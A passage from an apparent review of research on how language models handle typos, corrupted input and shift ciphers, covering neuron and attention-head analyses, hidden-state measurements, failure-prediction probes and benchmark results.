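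Gemma 2 models had many typo neurons in the first fifth of their layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models had many in the last fifth. All three families also had many in the middle layers. Tsuji and colleagues interpreted this pattern using the four-stage account of LLMs in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024). In this account, early layers combine tokens into words, and the next layers use the wider context to work out what the words mean. Later layers start to form a prediction, and the last ones sharpen it. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the early or late layers repair a word from its own tokens, while the middle layers use the rest of the prompt.

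This division is plausible, but they inferred it from where the neurons are and did not test it by changing the context. It also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that surrounding words barely affect the reconstruction of a scrambled word. Both could be true if models use context after they have partly rebuilt the word, but neither experiment shows this.

A typo neuron does not necessarily fix typos. In Gemma 2, Tsuji and colleagues compared 100 definitions that the model still answered correctly after a typo with 100 that it got wrong. In the 9B and 27B models (those with 9 and 27 billion parameters), wrong answers came with more typo neurons in the early layers. In all three Gemma 2 models, correct answers came with more typo neurons between about 20% and 40% of the way through the network. The early neurons may therefore be reacting to the damage, or even spreading it.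 Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot distinguish neurons that help from neurons that the typo has disrupted.

They also switched off the typo neurons and compared the effect with switching off the same number of random neurons. The table gives accuracy for six of the ten models. With every neuron on, accuracy on clean definitions was 100% by design.

| Model | Clean: random neurons off | Clean: typo neurons off | One typo: all neurons on | One typo: random neurons off | One typo: typo neurons off |
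|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 84% | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 93% | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98% | 96% | 95% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 83% | 94% | 93% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99% | 84% | 92% | 91% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 99% | 93% | 96% | 96% | 85% |

The typo neurons matter to the task even when there are no typos. In six of the ten models, switching them off reduced accuracy by more percentage points on clean definitions than on those with a typo. The drops were equal in Gemma 2 27B, and the other three models, all Qwen, lost more on definitions with a typo. The comparison is slightly biased toward larger drops on clean definitions, because accuracy on them started at 100% and could only go down. Even so, the results better fit a network that handles typos with its general mechanisms for processing words than one with a separate spelling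 corrector.

### Attention heads

The evidence for specialised heads is weaker. Tsuji and colleagues measured how evenly each head spread its attention over the prompt. Nearly all the heads that changed most in response to a typo spread their attention more widely, although one head in Gemma 2 9B attended to the broken pieces. Wider attention might mean the model is gathering context, or just that the typo has disrupted the head's usual pattern.

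Ablation results are inconclusive. In Gemma 2 2B, switching off the three heads that responded most to typos reduced accuracy on damaged definitions from 86% to 75%, compared with 80% for random heads. In Gemma 2 27B, switching off random heads did more harm, reducing accuracy from 95% to 33%, compared with 67% for the typo heads. Switching off 1.5% of the heads in a Llama model, whether random or chosen, left accuracy at 18% or less, and the model often produced fragments or endless repetition. Because the model was so badly impaired, this result reveals little about how it handles typos.

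### How far a typo shifts the hidden states

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how strongly a typo disturbs the hidden states and how far the disturbance spreads. They replaced letters in 100 prompts with neighbouring ones on the keyboard and gave the prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the misspelled token, the hidden state rotated by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer, while its length stayed about the same.

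The shift faded over the following words, falling to less than 15% of its original size about ten tokens after the typo. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a typo ten tokens before the end of the message turned the last hidden state by 4.7°, compared with an average of 34.6° between different prompts. An error at the very end has no later tokens over which its effect can fade. Changing a final question mark to a slash turned the last hidden state by 26.4°, about three quarters of that average.

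At the typo itself, however, the shift did not consistently shrink from one layer to the next. The vector there did not return to its clean direction, so any recovery must show up in the hidden states of later tokens. The fading at those tokens is consistent with recovery but does not prove it. Each later token has its own vector and draws on many earlier tokens, so the effect of changing one of them might fade even if the model never recovered the intended word.

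To measure the shift at the misspelled token itself, David and colleagues used only typos that leave the number of tokens unchanged, which excludes "youneg". They also tested a missing space, which changes how the tokenizer splits the text, but measured its effect ten tokens later, at the end of the message. The hidden state there turned by 3.4°. When the number of tokens changes, every later token moves to a new position, so the two versions no longer line up. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *How Perturbations Propagate* when they compared six kinds of damage. In GPT-2, an early and much smaller LLM, typos and random character changes made the hidden states less similar to the clean ones than swapping or shuffling tokens did. Part of this gap arose because the misalignment led them to compare the hidden states of different words.

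For the same reason, Chan and colleagues left typos out of their patching experiments, which used replaced and shuffled tokens. They restored the clean output of one head at a time. Restoring heads whose weights favour copying a token into the output tended to improve the model's predictions most. Each patch tests the causal effect of one head, but the link between copying and improvement is a correlation, and Chan and colleagues caution that it does not show that copying causes the improvement.

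### Tolerance without practice

LLMs train on text full of misspellings, which might be the only reason they can recover from errors. Garg and Beck tested whether training on errors is necessary by training two small transformers, with 4 and 10 layers, entirely on clean number sequences. Some sequences rose or fell by a constant amount, and others followed a rule such as adding 35 and then subtracting 15. The models had attention heads but no feed-forward neurons. Each number was a single token with a randomly assigned ID, so the models had to learn the order of the numbers from the sequences.

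Garg and Beck then damaged new sequences and asked for the next number. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the entries with zeros, numbers within the sequence's range, or numbers outside it. They never changed the last entry, because the answer depends on it. When they replaced 10% of the entries with zeros, the 10-layer model was right 95% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67% when they replaced 30%, and to 23% when they replaced 50%.

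A model can therefore tolerate some damage to its input without having trained on damaged text. The rule behind each of these sequences shows in many places, so a model that has learned to find the rule can still find it when some entries are wrong. The result does not show how much of an LLM's skill with misspelled words comes from training on damaged text, since a single typo can leave far fewer clues to the intended word.

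### From the damaged positions to the answer

To see where the damage mattered, Garg and Beck ran the model on a damaged sequence and copied in hidden states from a run on the clean sequence. They did this separately for the damaged and intact positions, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer changed per position.

In the first layer of the 10-layer model, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions had the larger effect, and the damaged ones had almost none. In the late layers, nearly all the effect was at the final position, where the model produces its answer. Garg and Beck found the same sequence in the five LLMs they tested on damaged reading-comprehension and multiple-choice questions. The layer at which intact positions began to have the larger effect depended on the task.

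Part of this pattern follows from how transformers work. Before the first attention step, the intact positions are identical in both runs, so copying them changes nothing. After the last layer, only the final position can affect the next token. The experiment shows when the change happens between these two points. By the middle of the small network, information from the damaged positions had already spread to other positions, so restoring the damaged ones came too late to help.

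The measurement also counts any change in the logit, whether it helps or hurts, so a large effect shows that a position matters but not that it repairs the input. For the LLMs, the test covered only words replaced by other words and scrambled words that kept the same number of tokens, so it provides little evidence about typos that split a word into more tokens.

Garg and Beck found no group of heads that recovery depended on. In the 10-layer model, they made some or all of the eight heads in one layer attend equally to every earlier position, so those heads could no longer select among positions. With all eight heads altered, accuracy averaged over the ten choices of layer was 95% with 10% of the entries damaged and 65% with 30% damaged, almost the same as for the unaltered model. If any one layer had been essential with 10% damaged, the average could not have exceeded 90%. They conclude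 that recovery draws on information accumulated in the residual stream over several layers. The test altered only one layer at a time, so heads in different layers could still be compensating for one another.

### What separates recovery from failure

In the 10-layer model, when the model recovered, the hidden state at the final position stayed close to its direction on the clean input, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 throughout the network. When the model failed, the similarity dropped to about 0.40 by the last layer. Garg and Beck summarise how well cosine similarity separates the two outcomes with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the small models, cosine similarity reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95, even among sequences with the same amount of damage.

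This evidence is correlational, and in the last layer it is nearly a restatement of the outcome. The model computes its answer from that layer's vector, so a vector close to the clean one will usually give the clean answer. In the LLMs, cosine similarity worked less well because successes and failures often had similar values, especially for misspellings and inserted sentences. A linear probe with access to the whole hidden state did better.

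Garg and Beck also examined how the answer's logit changes as a hidden state moves from its clean value to its damaged value. Let e be the difference between the two at the final position, and let g be the logit as a function of the hidden state h. They started from the clean state, moved a fraction α of the way along e, and compared the actual change in the logit with a straight-line prediction:

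error(α) = |[g(h + αe) − g(h)] − α∇g·e|

The gradient ∇g is the slope of the logit at the clean state. The error is zero if the logit changes linearly, so a large error means the change is nonlinear.

A quarter of the way along, the straight line predicted well for both successes and failures. At the full distance, its errors in the last layer were about six to eight times as large for failures as for successes. Garg and Beck conclude that failures pass through regions where the model's response is strongly curved. They argue that failures did not just move further from the clean state, because the ratio of failure errors to success errors grew along the way, from about 2 to about 4 in one comparison. But moving further through the same curved region can also increase this ratio, because higher-order bends matter more at greater distances. There is therefore good evidence that curvature and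 failure are correlated, but the cause of the correlation is less clear.

### Why damage is easier to detect than failure

Cosine similarity and the straight-line test both need the clean text, which a model in normal use does not have. Garg and Beck therefore trained a linear probe on the damaged prompt's hidden state alone, taken at the final position after the first layer. Before the model generated anything, the probe predicted whether it would fail, with a mean AUC of 0.78. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts caught 16% to 33% of all failures, depending on the model, compared with the 10% that random flagging would catch. The models failed on 58% to 77% of the flagged prompts.

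Those results combine lightly and heavily damaged prompts. Heavily damaged prompts fail more often, so the probe may have succeeded partly by estimating the amount of damage. It could still help decide which prompts to check, but at that setting it would miss at least two thirds of the failures.

Another probe classified prompts only as damaged or undamaged. On science questions given to the same LLMs, its AUC was between 0.95 and 0.97 after the first layer and rose above 0.98 in later layers. Detecting damage requires only an unusual feature, such as a misspelled word or a string of misplaced function words. Predicting failure also depends on whether the damaged part mattered, whether the rest of the prompt makes up for it, and the model's initial confidence in its answer.

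Corruption is harder to detect when it looks normal. In the 10-layer model, a probe on the first layer detected zeros with an AUC of 0.98, but numbers from within the sequence's range with an AUC of only 0.60. Zeros stand out in these sequences, but a plausible number looks wrong only beside its neighbours, as "form" does in "a letter form my mother". By the seventh layer, after the model had combined information from more of the sequence, the AUC for plausible numbers had risen to 0.84.

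*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why failure is hard to predict. The study tested rewordings rather than typos, using multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B had answered correctly before the rewording. The size of the internal shift did not by itself determine whether the answer changed. Predictions were much better when they also included the model's margin on the original question (how far the correct option led its nearest rival) and how much a set of later layers amplified the shift. With all three measures, the AUC was 0.95 for Qwen and 0.91 for Gemma. A system that receives only the damaged prompt does not have the original margin.

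The direction of the shift also matters, because one shift can raise the score of the correct answer while another of the same size lowers it. Hu and colleagues tested this causally in Qwen. In cases where a rewording had made the answer wrong, they added a correction to the output of one attention component. A correction towards the clean version restored the right answer in 16 of 37 failures, while random corrections of the same size restored it in none of 148 attempts.

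Whether a rewording caused a failure could also depend on the order of the answer options. Of 32 rewordings that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one of four orders, and none did so in all four. Typos may behave the same way, in which case one could not predict from the damaged words alone whether the model will fail.

### Training on damaged text

Garg and Beck then trained the 10-layer model further to predict the original numbers from sequences in which zeros had replaced some entries. Before this training, its accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the entries were damaged. After the model trained on sequences with half of their entries damaged, its accuracy did not fall to 50% until 90% of the entries were damaged. Its accuracy on clean sequences fell only slightly, from 99.9% to 99.7%.

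Replacing 70% of the entries in training made the model less robust than replacing 50%, and its clean accuracy fell to 92%. With 90% replaced, clean accuracy fell to 60%. This may be because heavily damaged sequences contain too little information for the model to learn the rule.

The additional training also made the model's response to damage more linear, with the largest change at around 50% damage. Because Garg and Beck controlled the training, they can say that it caused both the greater tolerance and the more linear response. They did not test whether the more linear response caused the greater tolerance, or whether both resulted from something else the model learned.

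Training Llama-3-8B on damaged questions brought less uniform benefits. The model improved most on reading comprehension, and when words were misspelled, replaced or deleted. It improved less on the multiple-choice questions, and no single amount of damage in training worked best in every case.

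## How the probability of the answer affects decoding: ciphers and reversed sentences

A reader who repairs a typo should consider which words are common, because the surviving letters leave some doubt about what the author meant. But when a cipher's rule is known, each encoded text has exactly one correct decoding, however unlikely the decoded sentence is. If a model still decodes ordinary sentences more accurately, the sentence's prior probability is influencing an answer that the input alone should determine.

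In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The version known as rot-13 uses a shift of 13 places. To decode "Fgnl urer", the reader moves every letter back 13 places:

| Received | F | g | n | l | u | r | e | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded | S | t | a | y | h | e | r | e |

F is the sixth letter, so counting back 13 places passes A and continues from Z down to S. The message is "Stay here".

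Suppose a decoded sentence begins "Are they now building a bridge of their" and the last encoded word is "bjy". The rule decodes it as "owl". The expected word, "own", would have been encoded as "bja". In the noisy-channel formula, the likelihood of receiving "bjy" is 1 if the word was "owl" and 0 if it was anything else. The posterior for "owl" is therefore 1, however improbable that word is in this sentence.

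### Probable and improbable sentences

McCoy and colleagues used this property in 2023 to test the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They prepared three sets of sentences:

| Set | How they made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | Took 100 sentences from an online news service | Are they now building a bridge of their own? |
| Medium probability | Replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length | Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own? |
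| Low probability | Shuffled the words of the medium set, except the first and last | Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own? |

They measured the probability of each sentence with GPT-2 and checked that the encoded versions were about equally probable in all three sets. The sets therefore differed in output probability, which is how common the correct answer is as a piece of text, but not noticeably in input probability. In a separate test, both models correctly spelled at least 99.8% of 1,000 common words, so an inability to identify the letters inside tokens cannot explain the results.

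GPT-4 did better on the more probable answers, both with rot-13 and in other tasks with a fixed rule:

| Task | GPT-4 accuracy, most probable answers | GPT-4 accuracy, least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
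| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

Reversal is the simplest of these tasks. The model receives "paintings. the with pleased totally not was he True," and has to write the words in the opposite order. Every word of the answer is already in the prompt, correctly spelled, so the model needs no knowledge of the alphabet. GPT-4 still failed on almost half of the improbable sentences. In one case, it wrote "not was he totally pleased" instead of "not was totally he pleased", which made the sentence a little closer to normal English.

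The article-swapping results are harder to interpret because the task's input and output share most of their words, so a probable answer usually comes with a probable input. McCoy and colleagues ran further experiments and concluded that the probability of the output was the more likely cause. GPT-4 was fairly good at forming words from initials, the task in the last row of the table, and its accuracy there depended less on whether the answer was a common word like "stopped" or a rare one like "gamelin".

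### Errors that turn odd sentences into fluent ones

If the prior causes the errors, they should tend towards common text. To test this, McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in each high-probability sentence with an unlikely word at most two edits away, then encoded the result in rot-13. Both models produced the more predictable sentence more often than the correct one. GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed", "otters" as "others", "beige" as "big" and "owl" as "own". In Pig Latin, it turned "yet with rust" into "yet with trust".

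In these cases, the models silently corrected text that contained no error. They also gave no useful warning. In September 2023, McCoy and colleagues collected 15 wrong answers that the GPT-4 chat service had given on counting, article swapping and a rarer cipher, and asked it to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 10. It rated every question 1, the easiest.

With less familiar ciphers, the answers had little relation to the input. GPT-4's rot-13 answers were on average 3.4 edits away from the correct sentence, but its rot-10 answers were 68.4 edits away. Many of the rot-10 answers were famous lines. GPT-4 decoded one sentence about collaborating with others as a motivational saying that begins "We are what we repeatedly do", and another sentence as the start of Hamlet's best-known speech.

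Other errors seem to have come from the wording of the instructions. In sentences encoded with a shift of two, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption" and "city council" as "code breaker". "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision" in ordinary text, so a general preference for common words would not produce this error. The instructions mentioned ciphers and decoding, which apparently made related words more likely in the answer, even though the message had nothing to do with those topics.

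### How an imperfectly learned rule lets the prior in

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule. A model that had learned the cipher perfectly would give every wrong decoding a likelihood of zero, so it would reject them all, however high their prior probability. But a neural network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, and when several candidates have some likelihood, the prior affects which one the model chooses.

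An invented example shows how little uncertainty this takes. Suppose that the prior in this context is 0.2 for "own" and 0.00001 for "owl", and that a model gives "bjy" a likelihood of almost 1 if the word was "owl". The result depends on the likelihood it gives "bjy" if the word was "own":

| Likelihood of "bjy" if the word was "own" | Posterior for "own" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |
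| 1 in 10,000 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.5% |

A model that mixes up these two letters once in ten thousand times has learned the cipher very well by most standards, yet it should still give the wrong word a higher probability. The example also suggests why errors with rot-10 were so extreme. GPT-4 had barely learned that cipher, so nearly every English sentence remained a candidate, and it output the most familiar ones.

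McCoy and colleagues' argument predicts the direction of the errors but does not explain how the network produces them. They do not claim that models actually calculate a likelihood and a prior.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to measure such a prior directly. They gave models random strings of letters, described them as encoded text and asked for the shift. A random string favours no shift over any other, so any consistent preference must come from the model. They represented the model's answers with this equation:

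y = u + δ + η

Here y is the model's log-probability for each shift relative to a reference shift, δ is the evidence in the prompt, η is random variation, and u is the prior. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so this is another form of the noisy-channel formula. For random strings, δ is zero, so averaging y over many prompts gives an estimate of u.

All three models in the experiment clearly preferred some shifts over others. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters concentrated on essentially one shift, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may reflect the shift of three that Julius Caesar used. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters spread its answers more widely and favoured higher shifts than the Gemma models. All three models are small, and the prior here concerns which cipher is in use, not which sentence it hides. Some numbers are also more common than others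 in any kind of text, so part of the preference may be unrelated to ciphers.

### Common and rare tasks

By this account, the prior should matter most for rules that are rare in training text, because a model should learn those least well. McCoy and colleagues counted shift ciphers in C4, a large collection of web pages, and found that shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. Tutorials tend to use shifts of 1 and 3, and online forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide puzzle solutions. On high-probability sentences, GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% with each of the other 22 shifts.

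Difficulty cannot explain these scores, because a shift of 2 requires less counting than a shift of 3, yet GPT-4's accuracy with it was 2%. Frequency does not fully explain them either, because rot-13 was by far the most common cipher in C4, but GPT-4 did better with the other two common ciphers. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents from C4.

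The same contrast appeared in tasks other than ciphers. GPT-4 correctly formed words from the first letters of other words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. It sorted words with 80% accuracy in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse alphabetical order. Sorting numbers served as a control, because web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order.

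The probability of the input had a weaker effect than the probability of the answer. McCoy and colleagues tested this by asking the models to encode the three sets of sentences instead of decoding them. In rot-13, GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of the high-probability sentences and 11% of the low-probability ones. Input probability made no statistically significant difference to GPT-4's performance on reversal, Pig Latin or initials.

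Encoding and decoding rot-13 are the same operation, because moving a letter 13 places forward gives the same result as moving it 13 places back. The only difference is whether the ordinary English is in the input or the answer. GPT-4 got 51% right when the English was in the answer and 21% right when it was in the input. For reversal, which also undoes itself, the figures were 97% and 86%. GPT-4 therefore had more trouble with strange answers than with strange inputs.

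Input frequency matters much more when no rule connects the input to the answer. In one test, GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned. A model cannot work out a birthday from a name, so it must have encountered the fact in training.

### Writing out the steps

McCoy and colleagues mostly asked models for the answer straight away. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model first writes out intermediate steps, such as decoding one letter per line, so it can apply the rule to each letter before it gives a word.

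Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with single words instead of sentences. All the words had seven letters and split into two tokens. They sorted the words into five groups by probability, from real words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and encoded them with all 25 shifts. They then asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode them.

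Without intermediate steps, GPT-4 scored zero with most shifts. When it decoded one letter at a time, its average accuracy rose to 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, which shows that it could do the underlying arithmetic. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore looked for other reasons why it failed with letters, and identified three influences on its accuracy:

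- **Probability.** With rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the words in the most probable group and 26% of those in the least probable group.
- **Memorisation.** Accuracy rose sharply at a shift of 13, the most common cipher in web text, although it is also the one that requires the most counting.
- **Number of steps.** Accuracy otherwise fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. A shift of 25 is easy because moving one place forward has the same effect as moving 25 places back.

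The difficulty of decoding a letter with a shift of n therefore depends on the smaller of n and 26 − n. GPT-4 sometimes shifted letters in the wrong direction, so with a shift of 20 it often moved them as if the shift were 6. When all three influences were included together in an analysis of GPT-4's answers, each was statistically significant, and the other two models showed similar trends.

The written steps also show where the prior has its effect. After decoding the letters one by one, the model has to join them into a word. If it has written S, T, A and Z, the word should be "STAZ", but it may write "STAY" instead. This helps if the Z was a mistake and does harm if the Z was right. The table gives Prabhakar and colleagues' results for 100 words of each kind, with totals calculated from their counts:

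| Words and cipher | All letters right | Letters right, final word wrong | Some letter wrong | Letter wrong, final word right | Final word right, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable, rot-4 | 26 | 7 | 74 | 34 | 53 |
| Improbable, rot-4 | 21 | 14 | 79 | 1 | 8 |
| Probable, rot-13 | 16 | 1 | 84 | 55 | 70 |
| Improbable, rot-13 | 16 | 9 | 84 | 19 | 26 |

GPT-4 decoded individual letters about equally well for probable and improbable words. Nearly all the difference in accuracy arose when it combined the letters into a word. In rot-13, it got every letter right for 16 of the 100 words in each group. Of the 84 words in each group with letter errors, it still gave the correct final word for 55 of the probable ones but only 19 of the improbable ones. For improbable words in rot-4, its final word was wrong in two thirds of the cases where it had decoded every letter correctly.

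This is the same process as recovery from a typo, except that the model made the errors itself. The letters it has written are a corrupted version of the answer, and it interprets them with a strong prior towards familiar words. Memorisation may explain why the model makes more repairs in rot-13. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could go straight from the encoded word to the answer in this common cipher, which gave it a second source of information when its letters were wrong.

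They also report that the final words were generally less accurate than the letters across the range of shifts. In these counts, that is true only for improbable words in rot-4, so whether the final step helps or harms accuracy overall seems to depend on the cipher and the words.

In another test, GPT-4 had to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. Accuracy fell to about what it had been without any steps. The steps had evidently helped because the model could use the written letters as further input, not because it had extra time.

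### A model trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example of a reasoning model, which is a model given additional training to work through problems before it answers. This training rewards correct solutions instead of predictable text, so it might have removed the effect of output probability. To test this, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the 2023 experiments with the September 2024 preview of o1.

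In the cipher task, o1's accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Its accuracy on the least probable answers was close to GPT-4's on the most probable, but the gap between the two extremes was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. In the other three tasks (Pig Latin, article swapping and reversal), o1's accuracy also rose with the probability of the answer. Its improvement over earlier models was especially large in article swapping.

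OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought but reports how many tokens it contains, which provides a second measure of difficulty. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more of these thinking tokens when the correct answer was improbable.

The five earlier models in the comparison had done much better on the common version of at least some tasks than on the rare version, but o1 at first scored about the same on both. Since many of its scores were close to 100%, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded probable sentences about equally well from ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13, but it did better with 13 when the sentences were less probable. Sometimes o1 used more thinking tokens on the rare version even when its scores were nearly the same. When it had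 to form a word from one letter of each word in a list, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens with second letters.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the training did not remove the effect. The model still generates its chain of thought by predicting text, so each step may be biased towards common text. It may also consider several lines of reasoning and favour the one with the most plausible result. Because the chain is hidden, they could not test either explanation.

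### Newer reasoning models

No published study appears to have repeated this comparison of probable and improbable answers with the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Newer tests do include ciphers, but mostly with answers that are easy to predict.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reuses the cipher words of Prabhakar and colleagues to compare ways of writing instructions. With a simple instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini decoded 93.6% at its lowest effort setting and 98.4% at its highest. These tests used only the most probable of the five groups of words, which matters because o1 scored 92% on probable sentences but 47% on improbable ones. Another style of instruction reduced o3-mini's score at the highest setting to 24.6%, mainly because the model gave its answers in the wrong format, so a low score in such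 a test does not always mean that the model failed to decode the words.

*SubTokenTest* (2026) also includes encoding and decoding tasks. One sample sentence is about education opening up opportunities, and a model could guess much of it after decoding a few words. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that every model it tested made many errors with names in two of its ciphers. Names are hard to predict, so this is consistent with output probability affecting decoding, but those ciphers also led to many reasoning failures.

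*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of three. The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", which is meaningless. GPT-4o described the method correctly and got the second word right, but gave the first as "ranker". The example shows that a model can apply the rule to one word and replace another with something more familiar. It doesn't show how often this happens, and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model.

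Given these gaps, high scores on ordinary sentences don't show whether the probability of the answer still affects current models. The models may apply the cipher so exactly that the prior no longer matters, as in the top rows of the invented example, or the effect may persist for improbable answers that nobody has yet tested.

### From ciphers to accidental errors

The cipher experiments show that models use the prior even where it can only mislead them about the input, but not that models rely on it too heavily when the input is uncertain, as it is with a typo. A cipher changes every letter by a rule that the prompt states, while a typo changes a few letters unpredictably, so several intended inputs are possible. A model that ignored the prior would make more mistakes with typos. For example, someone who types "a bridge of their owl" in a hurry probably meant "own".

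The size of the effect may not carry over either. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that models found difficult, because they needed errors to study. They claim that models find improbable answers harder than probable ones, not that models cannot produce them. Ordinary misspellings are far more common in training text than rot-13, so models have probably learned much more about how they arise. The closest parallels to these tasks are prompts whose wording determines the answer even though a more familiar answer is available, such as altered riddles or requests to copy unusual text exactly.

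A model that can run programs can decode a shift cipher with a few lines of code, which shift each letter correctly whether the result is a news report or nonsense. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the 2023 work, considered only models that process text and left those with code-running tools for later research. The study of o1 suggests such tools as a possible remedy. The model still has to copy the encoded text into the program and the result into its reply, and it could silently correct the text at either step.

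Code helps less with accidental errors. A program can reverse a specified rule, but no rule turns every mistyped "form" back into "from" without also changing the ones that were right. A program that repairs typos therefore needs a prior too.

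## Where recovery fails: reasoning problems and numbers

Models can usually work out what a misspelled word should be, but typos still lower their test scores. The loss ranges from almost nothing to most of the score, depending on the model, the task and which words are misspelled.

### How much accuracy typos cost

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* covers 12 languages and 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. Its typo generator replaces letters with ones from neighbouring keys, adds or drops letters, and swaps letters typed by different hands. It picks long words more often than short ones, because people make more mistakes in them, but it never alters numbers, whether written as digits or words. The table covers the instruction-tuned versions of the models, which have extra training in following requests. It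 shows the share of their score on typo-free prompts that they lost with one typo for every ten words, averaged over tasks and languages.

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger Gemma and OLMo models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but the largest Qwen model lost as much as the smallest. With seven typos for every ten words, the Qwen models were almost as good as on clean text at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but their accuracy on school mathematics fell from about 40% to about 27%. In one example, OLMo 2 7B was asked how many pieces of a 1,000-piece puzzle were left after one person placed a quarter of them and another placed a third of the rest. It correctly answered 500 in English,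 German and Russian, but typos led it to a wrong number in all three, even though every quantity was intact.

The difficulty of a test depends on the language and the kind of typo as well as the typo rate. With one typo for every ten words, the Gemma models' average score fell by 11.9% in Russian but rose by 2.0% in English, and the Qwen models' fell by 17.5% in Bengali. With seven typos for every ten words, Gemma 3 4B scored 38.8% on mathematics when the typos followed the keyboard layout, but 12.0% when they did not.

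In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested how well 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters could classify 500 requests to a voice assistant by what the user wanted, such as setting an alarm. Among the 28 models that got more than 30% of the clean requests right, typos lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 25.9 percentage points. Swapping neighbouring words lowered it by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference.

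Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean requests, at 71.8%, but it lost 11.7 points to typos. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.4% on clean requests and lost only 1.3 points, so the two were about level with typos, at 60% and 61%. Ganesh and colleagues used only one random set of typos, so another set might change these figures. They also limited output to 20 tokens. One small reasoning model reached that limit before giving an answer and scored zero even on clean requests. The limit may also have contributed to the largest loss, 25.9 points, which came from a larger model of the same type.

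Typos sometimes raise a model's score. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) added typos to the questions of four multiple-choice tests and gave them to models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Phi-3.5-mini lost up to 10.6% on a general knowledge test, but Gemma 2 2B scored higher with typos on a harder version of that test. Scores on a set of graduate-level science questions showed no clear trend. A model that is mostly guessing has little accuracy to lose, so small gains and losses on very hard questions may be due to chance.

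### Mistakes in the instructions

Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, studied errors typical of second-language writers. They put the errors in the translation instruction and left the text to be translated clean. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

The correlation between translation quality and a prompt's similarity to the clean version was 0.75 for spellings based on sound, such as "thees" for "this", 0.49 for other typical spelling errors, and 0.18 for simplified phrasing, such as "Make this text in" a given language. These correlations measure how consistently quality fell as prompts moved further from the clean version, but not how much it fell. Switching among four clean prompts affected quality more than most of the realistic errors did.

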